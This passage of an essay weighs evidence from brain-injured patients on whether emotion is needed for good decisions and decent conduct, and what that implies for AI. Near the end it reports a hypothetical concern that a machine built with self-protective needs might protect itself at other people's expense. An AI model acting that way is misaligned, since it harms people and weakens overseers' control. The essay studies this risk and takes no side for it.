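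Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, tested this in several ways. An experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on Roger's nose and brought him back to a mirror 15 minutes later. He noticed the mark, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. On two consecutive days, he also looked through 32 photographs, half of which included him, and correctly said whether he was in each one.

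In another test, Roger moved a box across a screen with a mouse while the computer took over for part of the time. His estimates of how much control he had were within the normal range at every level of control. Like most people, he felt more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. When he rated his own personality twice, a year apart, his answers were about as consistent as those of healthy people.

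He did struggle when the researchers cropped the photographs to show only faces, recognising himself in just eight of 16. He also insisted that he could smell normally, although he could not identify a lemon with his eyes covered. He described himself as reserved, which he had been before the illness, while his mother and sister described a much more outgoing man. Philippi and colleagues attribute this outdated self-image to his amnesia.

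Critics of an earlier study of Roger suggested that the tissue remaining in the damaged areas might explain the abilities he kept. Philippi's team replied that most of this tissue looked abnormal on scans, and that activity in the largest piece did not rise and fall with activity in the areas it normally works with. These findings make the critics' explanation unlikely but do not rule it out, especially for the left medial prefrontal cortex, where the damage was less complete.

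Another possibility is that other areas took over after the infection. The team answered that, if they did, the lost areas were not necessary for self-awareness. That is correct, but those areas may still contribute to it in healthy people. Damasio co-wrote the paper, which favours a role for the brainstem that he had already proposed, so he was not a neutral judge of the rival theories.

Roger is also relevant to the argument about EVR, because he lost much of the tissue that the somatic marker hypothesis depends on, including both amygdalae and most of his vmPFC. Yet he is cheerful, jokes constantly and has short bursts of anger, though he seems to feel little sadness or worry. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports that he was still emotionally aware of pain. He also collects matchbooks, pens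 and cotton balls, much as EVR kept broken fans. Since Roger does this without EVR's emotional flatness, that flatness is probably not what makes such patients hoard.

Roger's amnesia makes it impossible to judge whether he makes good decisions about money and work. He needs supervised care because he forgets almost everything that happens to him, and memory loss that severe would leave most people unable to manage their money or work, regardless of their emotional state.

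### Why one exception outweighs one deficit

Claiming that a brain area is necessary for an ability means claiming that nobody has the ability without the area, so one person who does refutes it. A person who has lost both is consistent with that claim, but also with the claim that the area only helps.

In practice, an exception is only as good as its documentation, because the scan may have missed some working tissue or the test may have been too easy. Suppose that an area is either necessary or merely helpful, and that if it is merely helpful, half of the people who lose it lose the ability. Suppose also that, if it is necessary, 5% of patients without the area will wrongly appear to have kept the ability. The Bayes factors for a single patient are then

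- deficit, in favour of necessity: 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9
- exception, against necessity: 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10

If better scans and tests reduce the error to 1%, the factor for an exception rises to 50, but the factor for a deficit rises only to 1.98. Careful study of one patient can therefore make an exception very strong evidence, but a deficit remains weak evidence of necessity however well researchers document it.

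This explains much of what happened in the three cases. H.M.'s mirror drawing was an exception, and no one has had to withdraw that finding. His amnesia was a deficit, and researchers needed other patients, monkeys and a post-mortem to work out which tissue damage caused it. S.M.'s fearlessness was also a deficit, and people treated it as proof that fear requires the amygdala until the carbon dioxide study found exceptions.

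EVR's bad decisions are a deficit too, so they are weak evidence that people need normal emotion to decide well. One person who decided well with equally weak emotions would be much stronger evidence against that claim than EVR is for it.

### Measuring EVR against the sturdier cases

H.M.'s case held up because researchers could compare the lost ability with a clearly preserved one, test both repeatedly, find the same pattern in other patients and run related experiments on animals. The table compares all four patients by these standards.

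| | H.M. | S.M. | Roger | EVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear spared ability | Learning motor skills | Panic at suffocation; recognising fear when told where to look | Recognising himself; judging his own control | IQ, memory and card sorting |
| Repeated testing | Over five decades | Over more than two decades | Same results on different days and a year apart | Four sessions of the card game |
| Further patients | Same pattern in Roger and others | Two others panicked; patients differ on recognising fear | Another patient was self-aware after losing the insula on both sides | Group studies find low card-game scores, but not how often lives fall apart |
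| Animal experiments | Support the memory loss, after early failures | Mixed | Less important, since one human exception is enough | Can test learning about rewards, but not careers or marriages |

EVR does well on the first standard, because his preserved abilities are as clear as H.M.'s. He also did poorly on the card game in repeated sessions, as did later patients.

The card game is only a substitute for what went wrong in EVR's life. Researchers could observe H.M.'s forgetting directly, but they couldn't reproduce EVR's bankruptcy under controlled conditions. Animal studies are even further from his problem. For example, *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning* describes an experiment that tested animals with planned frontal lesions on a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Such work can show which frontal areas help an animal learn what a rule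 is worth, but EVR passed the human version of that test.

A single case is also more convincing when independent teams have studied it. Researchers in Montreal, Massachusetts and San Diego all contributed to the evidence on H.M. and E.P., whereas much of the evidence on EVR came from Damasio's group.

The claim that EVR could do well on intelligence tests and still manage his life badly is about as secure as the claim that H.M. could learn skills without remembering the practice. The claim that EVR's weakened emotions caused his bad decisions is closer to the early description of S.M. as fearless. It fits the most striking observations, but researchers have not tested it as directly as when they told S.M. to look at the eyes.

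## What patients show about emotion and moral conduct

EVR's bad decisions mostly hurt EVR. People who worry about AI without feelings often fear a different danger, that a machine will hurt others because it does not care about them. Damasio shares this fear, and he and Paul Eslinger called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy".

### The psychopath comparison

Crable (2026), in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a news article from the university where Damasio works, describes AI agents as "by their very nature sociopathic" because sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain and AI feels nothing at all. Crable adds that human sociopaths are at least restrained by fear of what might happen to themselves, while machines are not. Developers train models to predict people's emotions and respond with sympathy, but Crable objects that human sociopaths learn to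 do the same and that it hardly stops them from doing harm. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan adds that nobody can foresee every decision a flexible system will make, so there can't be a safeguard for each one. Damasio wants a machine that acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Damasio and Kaplan also co-wrote, argues that artificial empathy without feeling promotes sociopathic behaviour. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes a similar prediction in his essay *Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths*, as reported by Futurism. But he is concerned with consciousness rather than emotion, so brain-damaged patients are less relevant to his argument.

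Patients could make the argument much stronger. Psychopaths differ from other people in many ways, so their behaviour alone cannot show that a lack of feeling causes it. But suppose a man behaves decently for 35 years, until an injury weakens his compassion and guilt while leaving his intelligence and his knowledge of right and wrong intact. If he begins to mistreat people, knowing the rules was not enough to keep him decent. It might not be enough for a machine that has learned the rules but feels nothing.

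### Acquired sociopathy

In 1975 Blumer and Benson described patients who had become apathetic, irritable and uninhibited after damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. They called the condition "pseudopsychopathy", and ten years later Eslinger and Damasio introduced the term "acquired sociopathy". Both names compare the patients with psychopaths, who have shallow emotions and little empathy and tend to be impulsive and irresponsible.

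According to *Pseudopsychopathy* (2006), a book chapter on these patients, ordinary or "developmental" psychopathy emerges in childhood and adolescence in people with no gross brain lesion. Acquired sociopathy instead follows a brain injury, often in someone who had behaved well until then.

The behaviour differs too. EVR was unreliable and reckless, but his manners and temper were fine, and the case reports do not describe him cheating or attacking anyone. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which vmPFC patients talked to a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. The patients were tactless but not predatory. They used inappropriate nicknames, held eye contact for too long and volunteered very private information, such as having felt guilty about cheating on a wife.

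Researchers at the University of Iowa have compared vmPFC patients with healthy people and other brain-injured patients on a wide range of psychopathic traits, using questionnaires and reports from people who knew them. The vmPFC patients scored significantly higher than healthy people only on fearlessness. If the damage regularly turned people into psychopaths, even a small study should have found higher scores on other traits too.

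Psychopaths may also be a poor example of people without feeling. The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* reports a study in which psychopathic criminals seemed able to feel some empathy when asked to imagine themselves in another person's situation. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, said they have a switch for empathy that seems to be off by default. If he is right, at least part of their problem is that they do not use a capacity they have.

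### Harming one person to save several

Moral judgement is easier to test than conduct. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) presented 50 imaginary situations to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with other brain injuries and 12 healthy people. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses had used interviews and family reports to rate how impaired the six vmPFC patients were in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five of the six had the most severe rating on all three.

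Eighteen of the situations had no moral content. Another 11 involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The remaining 21 involved direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Ten other volunteers rated how emotional the proposed actions were, from 1 to 7. Direct harms averaged 5.9 and indirect harms 3.0.

The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral situations or the indirect harms, but the vmPFC patients accepted direct harm more often. The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. In these, the patients' odds of accepting the harm (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing) were 4.7 times those of healthy people. So if healthy people accepted such harms 40% of the time (odds of 0.67), the patients would accept them about 76%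 of the time (odds of 3.1).

The other eight cases included abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients refused in all eight, as did nearly everyone in the comparison groups. This result matters more for the psychopath comparison than the difference that made the study famous, because people with severely reduced empathy and guilt still rejected cruelty when it had no good purpose.

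Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules learned before their injuries. One rule forbids harming people, and another favours the greatest total welfare. Patients who follow both will answer normally unless the rules conflict, and then they lack the emotional reaction that would stop most people from pushing a man off a bridge. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it does not say why the patients so often chose the greater total welfare when they also knew the rule against harm.

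In each of the 13 hard cases, the patients were more likely than either comparison group to accept the harm. The same six patients answered all 13, so the results are not independent confirmations, which makes later studies important. Schneider and Koenigs cite two more, led by Ciaramelli in 2007 and Thomas in 2011, that found the same tendency. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar findings in people with other frontal injuries and in people with a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

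In 2009 a team led by Moretto also measured skin conductance. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger responses to such dilemmas were less likely to accept the harm, and that vmPFC patients did not produce these responses before accepting it. This links the answers to emotion more directly than the lesion does, but the sweating could result from the judgement rather than cause it, as in the card game.

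Patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain showed the opposite pattern. They accepted harm for the greater good less often than healthy people and were more aroused during the task (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*). This supports a link between arousal and refusing to do harm. It also shows that damage to an area known mainly for memory can change moral answers, so an unusual answer does not prove that an injury has weakened someone's emotions.

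### What the answers mean

A person might agree to push the man off the bridge either out of concern for the five or because the man's death doesn't bother them. *Reduced empathic concern* favours the second explanation for the patients. But utilitarians, who judge an action by its effect on everyone's welfare, would say that pushing him is right, so counting such answers as signs of moral damage assumes that utilitarians are wrong.

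The dilemmas are also imaginary. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that nobody in these studies faced any consequences, so we don't know what they would have done in a real emergency. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports that Damasio and his colleagues gave a similar warning about their own results.

Other findings look more like a fault in moral judgement. Patients with vmPFC damage judge failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people do, because they give more weight to the outcome. An example is a woman who puts what she believes is poison in a friend's coffee, when it is actually sugar. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that these patients cannot consider information beyond what they currently perceive, such as another person's intentions. If so,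 at least part of the problem is cognitive. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, say the area's exact function in moral dilemmas is still unclear, though their title proposes that it regulates emotion.

### Unfair offers, sharing and trust

Economic games come closer to real conduct because players can win or lose real money. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much to share, and the other cannot refuse. In the Trust Game, one player gives money to another, the experimenter usually multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return.

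If vmPFC damage left people able only to calculate without emotion, they would act as if they cared only about their own winnings. The table compares that prediction with the results that Schneider and Koenigs review.

| Game | Someone who cares only about their own winnings | vmPFC patients compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Accepts any offer above zero | Reject unfair offers more often |
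| Dictator Game | Shares nothing | Share less |
| Trust Game | Repays nothing | Repay less |

The patients' lower generosity fits cold calculation, but their rejection of unfair offers does not, because they gave up money by refusing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to quick anger, which the patients show when someone directly frustrates or provokes them, even though their compassion and guilt are weakened.

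A simple formula of a kind that economists use shows how both changes could occur in the same person:

value of a split = own money − a × (other player's lead) − g × (own lead)

Here a is how much the player resents being behind, and g is how guilty they feel about being ahead. Suppose someone offers the player $2 out of $10, leaving the other player $6 ahead. Rejecting the offer is worth 0. If a is 0.2, accepting is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the player accepts. If a is 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the player rejects. When the player has $10 to share as they like, an even split is worth 5 and keeping everything is worth 10 − 10g, which is 4 if g is 0.6 and 9 if g is 0.1. A player with more resentment (a = 0.5) and less guilt (g = 0.1) therefore rejects the unfair offer and also keeps the whole $10.

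The formula has two adjustable weights and can fit many patterns, so it shows only that the explanation is consistent. The patients are a poor model of an unfeeling machine. In the formula, an agent with no resentment and no guilt has a = 0 and g = 0. If it wanted only money, it would accept the $2 and keep the $10. Some of the patients' worst behaviour seems to come from resentment, which such an agent would not have.

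Anger may have little to do with the rejections. In a 2009 study led by Moretti, patients rejected fewer unfair offers when the money was more visible and immediate, so they may undervalue abstract or delayed rewards. *Response to Greene* (Moll and de Oliveira-Souza, 2007) argues that the patients' dilemma answers and rejected offers together are evidence against general emotional blunting, and that the damage affects only some moral feelings.

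The evidence for reduced generosity is more consistent. In another experiment, eight vmPFC patients gave less money than other people to a stranger who seemed to be suffering. This could reflect weakened empathy, although in the study Dolan reports, vmPFC patients chose tasks requiring empathy as often as anyone else.

### Damage in early childhood

Most of the patients in these studies had learned right from wrong before their injuries. A machine that never had feelings would be more like someone whose brain was damaged in infancy, and some known patients with such early damage behaved much worse.

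The oldest well-studied case is J.P., born in Louisville, Kentucky, in 1912. Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues found a film of his post-mortem examination, which showed massive damage to both frontal lobes. They attribute the damage to bleeding during a difficult birth (*Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, 2023). As a boy, J.P. was so polite that his first-grade teacher began writing to congratulate his parents, then looked up and saw him exposing himself to the class. As a teenager he stole cars, drove in whatever direction they were facing until the fuel ran out, and then called his parents to fetch him. Once he took a young woman to dinner, stole her purse while she was in the restroom and went to Alabama. Police arrested him 12 times between the ages of 19 and 31.

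J.P. had a normal IQ and an excellent sense of right and wrong in the abstract, but he did not apply it to himself. Still, he was not much like the popular image of a psychopath. None of his 12 arrests involved violence. His psychiatrist, Spafford Ackerly, who followed him for more than 40 years, wrote that J.P. never held grudges or picked fights and that his petty crimes were unpremeditated. J.P.'s letters home were affectionate. During a stressful research interview in middle age, his stress hormones were at twice the normal level, although he was not known to show anxiety. He evidently had some feelings, so a complete lack of them cannot explain his behaviour.

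*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes two patients who were more dangerous. G.K., who had a brain injury in his first week, went to prison eight times on charges that included assault and forgery. M.H., who was hit by a car when she was four, cut her sister with glass and threatened her family with a knife.

Price and colleagues asked G.K. and M.H. whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. G.K. said the man should, because life matters more than money and is "sacred". But after G.K. got a vulnerable woman pregnant, he worried mainly that her father might kill him. M.H. said the man should not, because he would go to jail and "fry in the electric chair". Both patients also did badly on problems with no moral content. For example, G.K. found only two of the four ambiguities in directions for a lost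 driver, and M.H. found none. Their trouble with other people may therefore have come partly from poor reasoning or an inability to take another person's point of view.

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two more adults, both injured before they were 16 months old. They had normal basic mental abilities but behaved badly towards others. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems.

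The most direct comparison is a 2014 study by Taber-Thomas and colleagues, who gave moral dilemmas to people with early vmPFC damage. These patients were more willing than others to accept breaking rules or hurting people for their own benefit. Psychopaths showed the same pattern, but people injured as adults rejected selfish harm, as healthy people did. The early-onset group also accepted the action in most of the easy cases where it helped others, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*. The researchers took this to mean that these patients valued other people's welfare but had trouble weighing it against their own interests.

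These results suggest that emotion may matter most while a person is learning how to behave. A boy who hits his sister sees her cry, gets into trouble and feels bad about both. After enough such episodes, he may treat hitting as wrong even when he feels nothing at the time. If he loses much of his emotion as an adult, he keeps the habit. A child who never felt bad might learn to recite the rule, as J.P. did, without it affecting his behaviour. This is the best support from patients for the warning about unfeeling AI.

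Upbringing weakens this support. J.P.'s father was rigid and hit him, while his mother alternated between overprotecting him and being irritable with him. His parents paid for the damage he caused, and Ackerly gave the courts information that led them to drop charges, so J.P. escaped many consequences he might have learned from. Upbringing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Price and colleagues don't describe either of their patients' homes as especially chaotic, and four of G.K.'s five brothers finished college. But a brain injury also changes how other people treat a child. J.P.'s classmates often beat him up, and one school after another sent him elsewhere.

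The samples are also tiny, and many of these people came to researchers' attention because they had behaved badly. A lawyer took J.P. to Ackerly to keep him out of jail, and G.K. and M.H. came to psychiatrists because of what they had done. This is selection on the outcome, which also affected the first card-game study. In 2009 Anderson and colleagues examined seven people with prefrontal damage from before the age of five. Five of them, like J.P., had fairly normal intelligence but poor social functioning. That suggests the pattern is common, but seven people are too few to show how common.

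Early damage also impairs more than emotion. J.P. couldn't plan ahead, rarely learned from experience and acted on whatever caught his attention, such as a key left in a car. Someone with normal emotions but no self-control might also steal cars, so his thefts may not have resulted from impaired emotion.

### Knowledge, judgement and behaviour

Moral knowledge is the best preserved ability in these patients. Adults with vmPFC damage keep it, and J.P. and G.K. learned at least the general moral principles despite very early injuries. M.H. and Anderson's two patients are evidence that early damage can leave moral understanding crude, but M.H. had an IQ of 78, so her answers may partly reflect low general ability.

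Brain damage in adulthood changes moral judgement in limited ways. Patients more often accept direct harm to one person for the sake of several, and they give too little weight to intentions, but they do not come to approve of selfish cruelty. Damage early in life is associated with a more selfish pattern. Weak emotion plausibly contributes to this pattern, but nobody has separated its effect from that of poor reasoning.

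The warning about AI concerns behaviour, which is where the evidence is weakest. Adults with vmPFC damage share less, repay less and reject more unfair offers in small games, and in everyday life they are often tactless and irritable, but this does not amount to psychopathy. Some people with early damage have committed serious crimes, but we cannot tell from their cases whether a lack of feeling, poor self-control or their treatment by other people did the most harm. The patients therefore give some reason to worry about an agent that learns morality without emotion, but they do not show that it would behave like a psychopath.

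## Whether a human deficit tells us what an AI needs

In *Damasio's Error*, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2009) compares the argument from Damasio's patients to the mistake of concluding that a car needs a working horn to start because damage to the battery both silences the horn and stops the car from starting. Emotion and good decisions could likewise both depend on the same mechanism without depending on each other.

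Even if this objection fails, and EVR decided badly because he had lost his emotional signals, it would not follow that a machine needs such signals. EVR's brain had always worked with them, while a machine may never have had them.

### Losing a part and never having had it

In a car without power steering, the driver turns the steering wheel a long way to turn the road wheels a little, which keeps the effort manageable. With power steering, a motor supplies most of the force, so designers can reduce how far the steering wheel has to turn. Suppose the steering wheel turns 24 degrees for each degree of the road wheels in the first car, and 15 in the second. If the motor fails, the second car's driver has to push about 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6 times as hard as the first car's driver, assuming the cars weigh the same. The failure shows that the second car depends on its motor, but many cars have been designed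 to steer without one.

EVR's brain had worked with emotional signals for 35 years, and none of our ancestors had to manage without them. We should therefore expect a person who loses these signals to do badly, whether or not another kind of mind needs them.

Even in people injured in infancy, such as J.P., the brain grew from the usual human genetic plan, in which other areas develop to work with the missing one. These patients may seem closer to a machine that never had emotion, but none of them has a brain built to work without it.

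### The job and the human way of doing it

Every car needs some kind of steering but not a motor to assist it, so we need to know which of the two emotion is more like. To find out, we have to separate the jobs emotion does from the human way of doing them. If we grant that EVR's losses caused his bad decisions, his emotional signals had been doing at least three jobs. They ranked his options, ended his deliberation and made him care about distant outcomes.

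A value function can rank options and take distant outcomes into account. Stopping may look harder, since EVR could compare restaurants for hours, but a simple rule can do it. Suppose restaurants are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and the best one so far scores b. The chance that the next one is better is (10 − b)/10, and if it is better, it is better by (10 − b)/2 on average. One more visit therefore improves dinner by an average of

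(10 − b)² ÷ 20

points. If each visit costs half a point in lost time, another visit is worth making only while this figure is above 0.5, which means until b reaches about 6.8. A program that follows this rule will take the first restaurant that scores above 6.8, and it will visit about three on average.

The rule still needs the scores and the cost of a visit. A person may get these from emotion, while a program can get them from its developer or learn them from past results.

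In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) thinks the claim that intelligence needs emotion is sometimes just the truism that nobody acts without a motive or chooses without a preference. A general preference for saving effort can last a lifetime, and it has little in common with the fear of a stampeding herd. If emotion is defined more narrowly, as one process disrupting another, he thinks intelligence does not require it, since such disruptions can interfere with sensible decisions.

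He adds that people can settle conflicts between their motives coldly, from preferences or learned principles, and says this is obvious from his own experience. His experience is weak evidence against Damasio, because Damasio thinks somatic markers can work without a person noticing them. It does show that the feeling of being emotional is not what settles these conflicts.

EVR's case is consistent with the claim that some component of an agent must rank its options, and with the stronger claim that this component must be emotion. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, so the weaker one is always at least as probable, whatever the patients show. The weaker claim is also nearly true by definition, because an agent that reliably chooses well must somehow treat better options differently from worse ones, and "ranking" need not mean more than that. We don't need a patient to establish it.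 The stronger claim does need evidence, but EVR's brain ranked options with emotion, so his case can't show whether something else would have worked.

### How far one patient should change your mind

Assume that humans need emotion to decide well. Two hypotheses about other agents remain:

- Every capable agent needs emotion.
- Humans need it, but some other capable agents do not.

Under either hypothesis, a person who loses emotion should decide badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a case like EVR's has a probability of 0.9 if every capable agent needs emotion and 0.8 if only humans do. The second number is slightly lower because, if emotion has a substitute, an injured brain might sometimes find it. Someone who gave the first hypothesis a probability of 0.30 before hearing about EVR should then raise it to

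0.9 × 0.30 ÷ (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The Bayes factor is only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so a person's prior probability affects their conclusion far more than the patient's case does. Someone who started at 0.90 would end at 0.91, and the two people would still disagree almost as much as before.

More patients would not help much. They could make it more certain that humans need emotion, but both hypotheses already include that.

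Evidence from other kinds of agent could separate the hypotheses. Suppose researchers studied a very capable agent and found nothing in it that resembled emotion. If every capable agent needs emotion, the researchers must have missed it, which might have a probability of 0.02. If only humans need emotion, the finding might have a probability of 0.5. These numbers are also invented, but they make the finding 25 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the probability of the first would fall from 0.33 to about 0.02. The researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as emotion.

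The opposite result would be just as informative. Engineers might build agents in many ways, without copying people, and find that none became capable until it developed something like emotion.

Researchers would learn more by training two agents from the start, one with such a component and one without, and giving the second a fair chance to find another way of doing the same jobs. Removing the component from a finished agent would repeat EVR's injury in a machine. If the agent then failed, the failure would show only that this particular agent had come to rely on the component.

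### Evolution and human writing

Some arguments for giving machines emotion don't depend on patient cases. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that human emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors and have changed only a little since, yet still serve people well in a very different world. He thought this might be because they are simple, and simple mechanisms are useful in a broader range of situations than complex ones. He gave hunger as an example of failure, because it misleads people when food is abundant, though he wasn't sure it counts as an emotion.

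This adds a reason to think that emotion is good design, whereas the patients show at most that humans depend on it. The reason would be stronger if emotion had evolved independently many times, as eyes did. But dogs, rats and humans inherited much of their emotional machinery from common ancestors, so their success is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Octopuses are very distantly related to us, so finding that they had evolved similar states separately would be a better hint. Even so, every animal has to feed and protect a body using slow nerve cells and limited energy. An engineer without those constraints might reasonably try emotion first and still end up with something else.

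Training on human writing is a more specific reason to expect an AI to depend on emotion. A language model learns to predict text written by people whose choices depended on their feelings. It may therefore learn to weigh options using something like fear or regret, even if a machine trained in another way would not. Sutskever left this possibility open.

If so, emotion could be unnecessary for agents in general and still matter for language models. EVR's case would then be a better guide to language models than to chess programs. However, people also write budgets, checklists and instruction manuals, so a model can learn from the same text how to choose without emotion. A model might also describe regret accurately without regret affecting its choices. And if training on text does give a model what EVR lacked, developers have less reason to add it themselves.

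### Minsky and Picard

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued for emotion in machines eight years before Damasio's book. *16.1 Emotion*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), treats emotions as kinds of thought, each produced by a specialised part of the mind. In Minsky's example, a tired person wants to keep working. The part he calls Work brings up a fantasy about a Professor Challenger, which arouses Anger, and Anger keeps Sleep away. Minsky considers this as rational as using a stick to reach something.

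Marvin Minsky thought that any goal would conflict with others if it lasted long enough, so no long project could succeed without some defence against competing interests. He therefore asked "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". He suspected that machines able to alter their own abilities would need many checks and balances to keep them from becoming so committed that they did only one thing, or so unconcerned that they wandered aimlessly.

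Minsky's argument applies more directly to machines than the patient cases do, because a machine can have conflicting goals whether or not it has anything like a human brain. But the argument supports only a need for checks and balances. An ordinary computer's operating system uses priorities and time limits to share the processor among competing programs, and few people would call those mechanisms emotions.

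A defender of Minsky could reply that fixed priorities are too rigid for a robot in a dangerous place, which must drop what it is doing when something urgent happens. Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that intelligent robots with limited resources in fast-changing environments would need mechanisms that made emotional states possible, such as a fast, crude alarm that could interrupt a slower process. Sloman rejects some readers' conclusion that such robots need emotions, because a side effect of a necessary mechanism need not be necessary itself. For example, burnt toast will sometimes set off a fire alarm sensitive enough to be useful, but nobody needs the false alarms.

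Rosalind Picard of MIT relied more on the patients. In her 1995 report *Affective Computing*, she took Damasio's work to show that too little emotion can damage reasoning as badly as too much. She compared his patients to the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, whose built-in laws can conflict and leave them unable to decide. But the report was mainly about computers that recognise and express emotion. Picard doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, and the report did not cover machines driven by emotion.

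Picard's report also contains an argument that doesn't depend on the patients. Any set of premises has infinitely many valid conclusions. From "it is raining", for example, one can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". Logic alone doesn't determine which conclusions are worth drawing, and she suggested that emotion spares people the endless search. Machines face the same problem, so this is a better argument about AI than anything in EVR's case. But it implies only that a reasoner needs some kind of filter, and a chess program already has one when it abandons unpromising lines of play early.

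Picard later accepted that a filter need not be emotional. Her *Affective Computing: Challenges* (2003) discusses the objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. She still thought emotion was vital to human intelligence, but granted that intelligence in general might not require it. Engineers might find something like the wheel, which does some of the work of legs but has no precise counterpart in people or animals. *Artificial Emotion* similarly holds that whether an AI should have emotion depends on its purpose.

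She also describes a machine that could use something like emotion. Her colleague Cynthia Breazeal was working on the controller for an expensive robot with 61 degrees of freedom, which could move in many ways, including some that would damage it. Breazeal wanted to give it internal warnings that would steer it away from those movements. The reason was the cost of repairs, which doesn't depend on EVR's case.

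### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that machines should have a vulnerable body to regulate. Living things keep their internal states, such as temperature, within the range they can survive, a process called homeostasis. Damasio regards feelings as the mental expression of how well this process is going. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* presented the proposal as a way to make robots smarter.

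Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a simple version on a neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The vulnerable part was the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. It first simulated learning from recent images at the old rate and at the new one, then kept whichever rate gave better results.

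The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping two labels, so the network had to call, for example, every zero a nine and every nine a zero. They compared the self-regulating network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random. Without any swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate by a small margin. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating network kept learning. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

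This is the right kind of comparison because the networks with a constant rate never had the component, so their performance can't reflect the effects of losing it. The results suggest that vulnerability is useful in a fast-changing world, but not that every agent needs it, since the network without it performed better when nothing changed.

It is also unclear whether vulnerability produced the benefit. A network might do just as well without ingesting digits if it regularly tried a higher and a lower learning rate on recent images and kept the best one. Man and colleagues did not test this alternative or standard methods of adjusting the learning rate. In their published pseudocode, the change in the rate also depends on the network's prediction of the digit, not the digit's true label. If the network misclassifies a 3 as an 8, it tests a higher rate instead of a lower one before adopting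 it, so in that version the error does not harm the network the way eating a poisonous berry harms an animal.

Later proposals also separate the body's role from human biology. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a low battery, a damaged sensor or an overloaded processor could serve as a bodily need, but only if it redirected the system's attention and actions. A written message about the battery would not be enough. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent in a virtual environment that must balance three different needs to survive. Since it cannot attend to all of them at once, it has to set priorities, much as Minsky expected. Such an agent is useful evidence that engineers can build needs into a machine. Showing that capable agents must have needs would also require showing that designs without them fail.

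Man and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with something to lose might protect itself at other people's expense. Man and Damasio had suggested adding more feelings, so that the machine could understand other people's interests and empathize with them. Patients with vmPFC damage give some reason to doubt that this would make the machine behave decently. They can be quick to anger when someone treats them unfairly, yet feel less guilt and share less money. In humans, at least, feelings that protect oneself can outlast some of those that protect other people, so an engineer who gave a machine the first kind could not assume it would also have the second.

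## What experiments on AI systems show

Researchers can study how an AI agent decides directly, rather than infer it from a brain-damaged patient. They can give the agent the same card game as the patient, test it on real work, and strengthen or weaken its internal states to see how its decisions change.

### Language models at the card game

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 120 people and five language models play an 80-round version of the Iowa Gambling Task, with treasure chests instead of card decks. Judging by the reported counts, each model played 120 games. The people and models got the same instructions, including a hint that some chests were worse than others. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's are much stronger.

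The table shows what players chose in the last ten rounds. The final column, derived from the study's rank statistics, is the chance that a randomly chosen game by the model beats a randomly chosen person's game.

| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Both good decks | Chance of beating a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% | – |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% | 95% |
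| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% | 92% |
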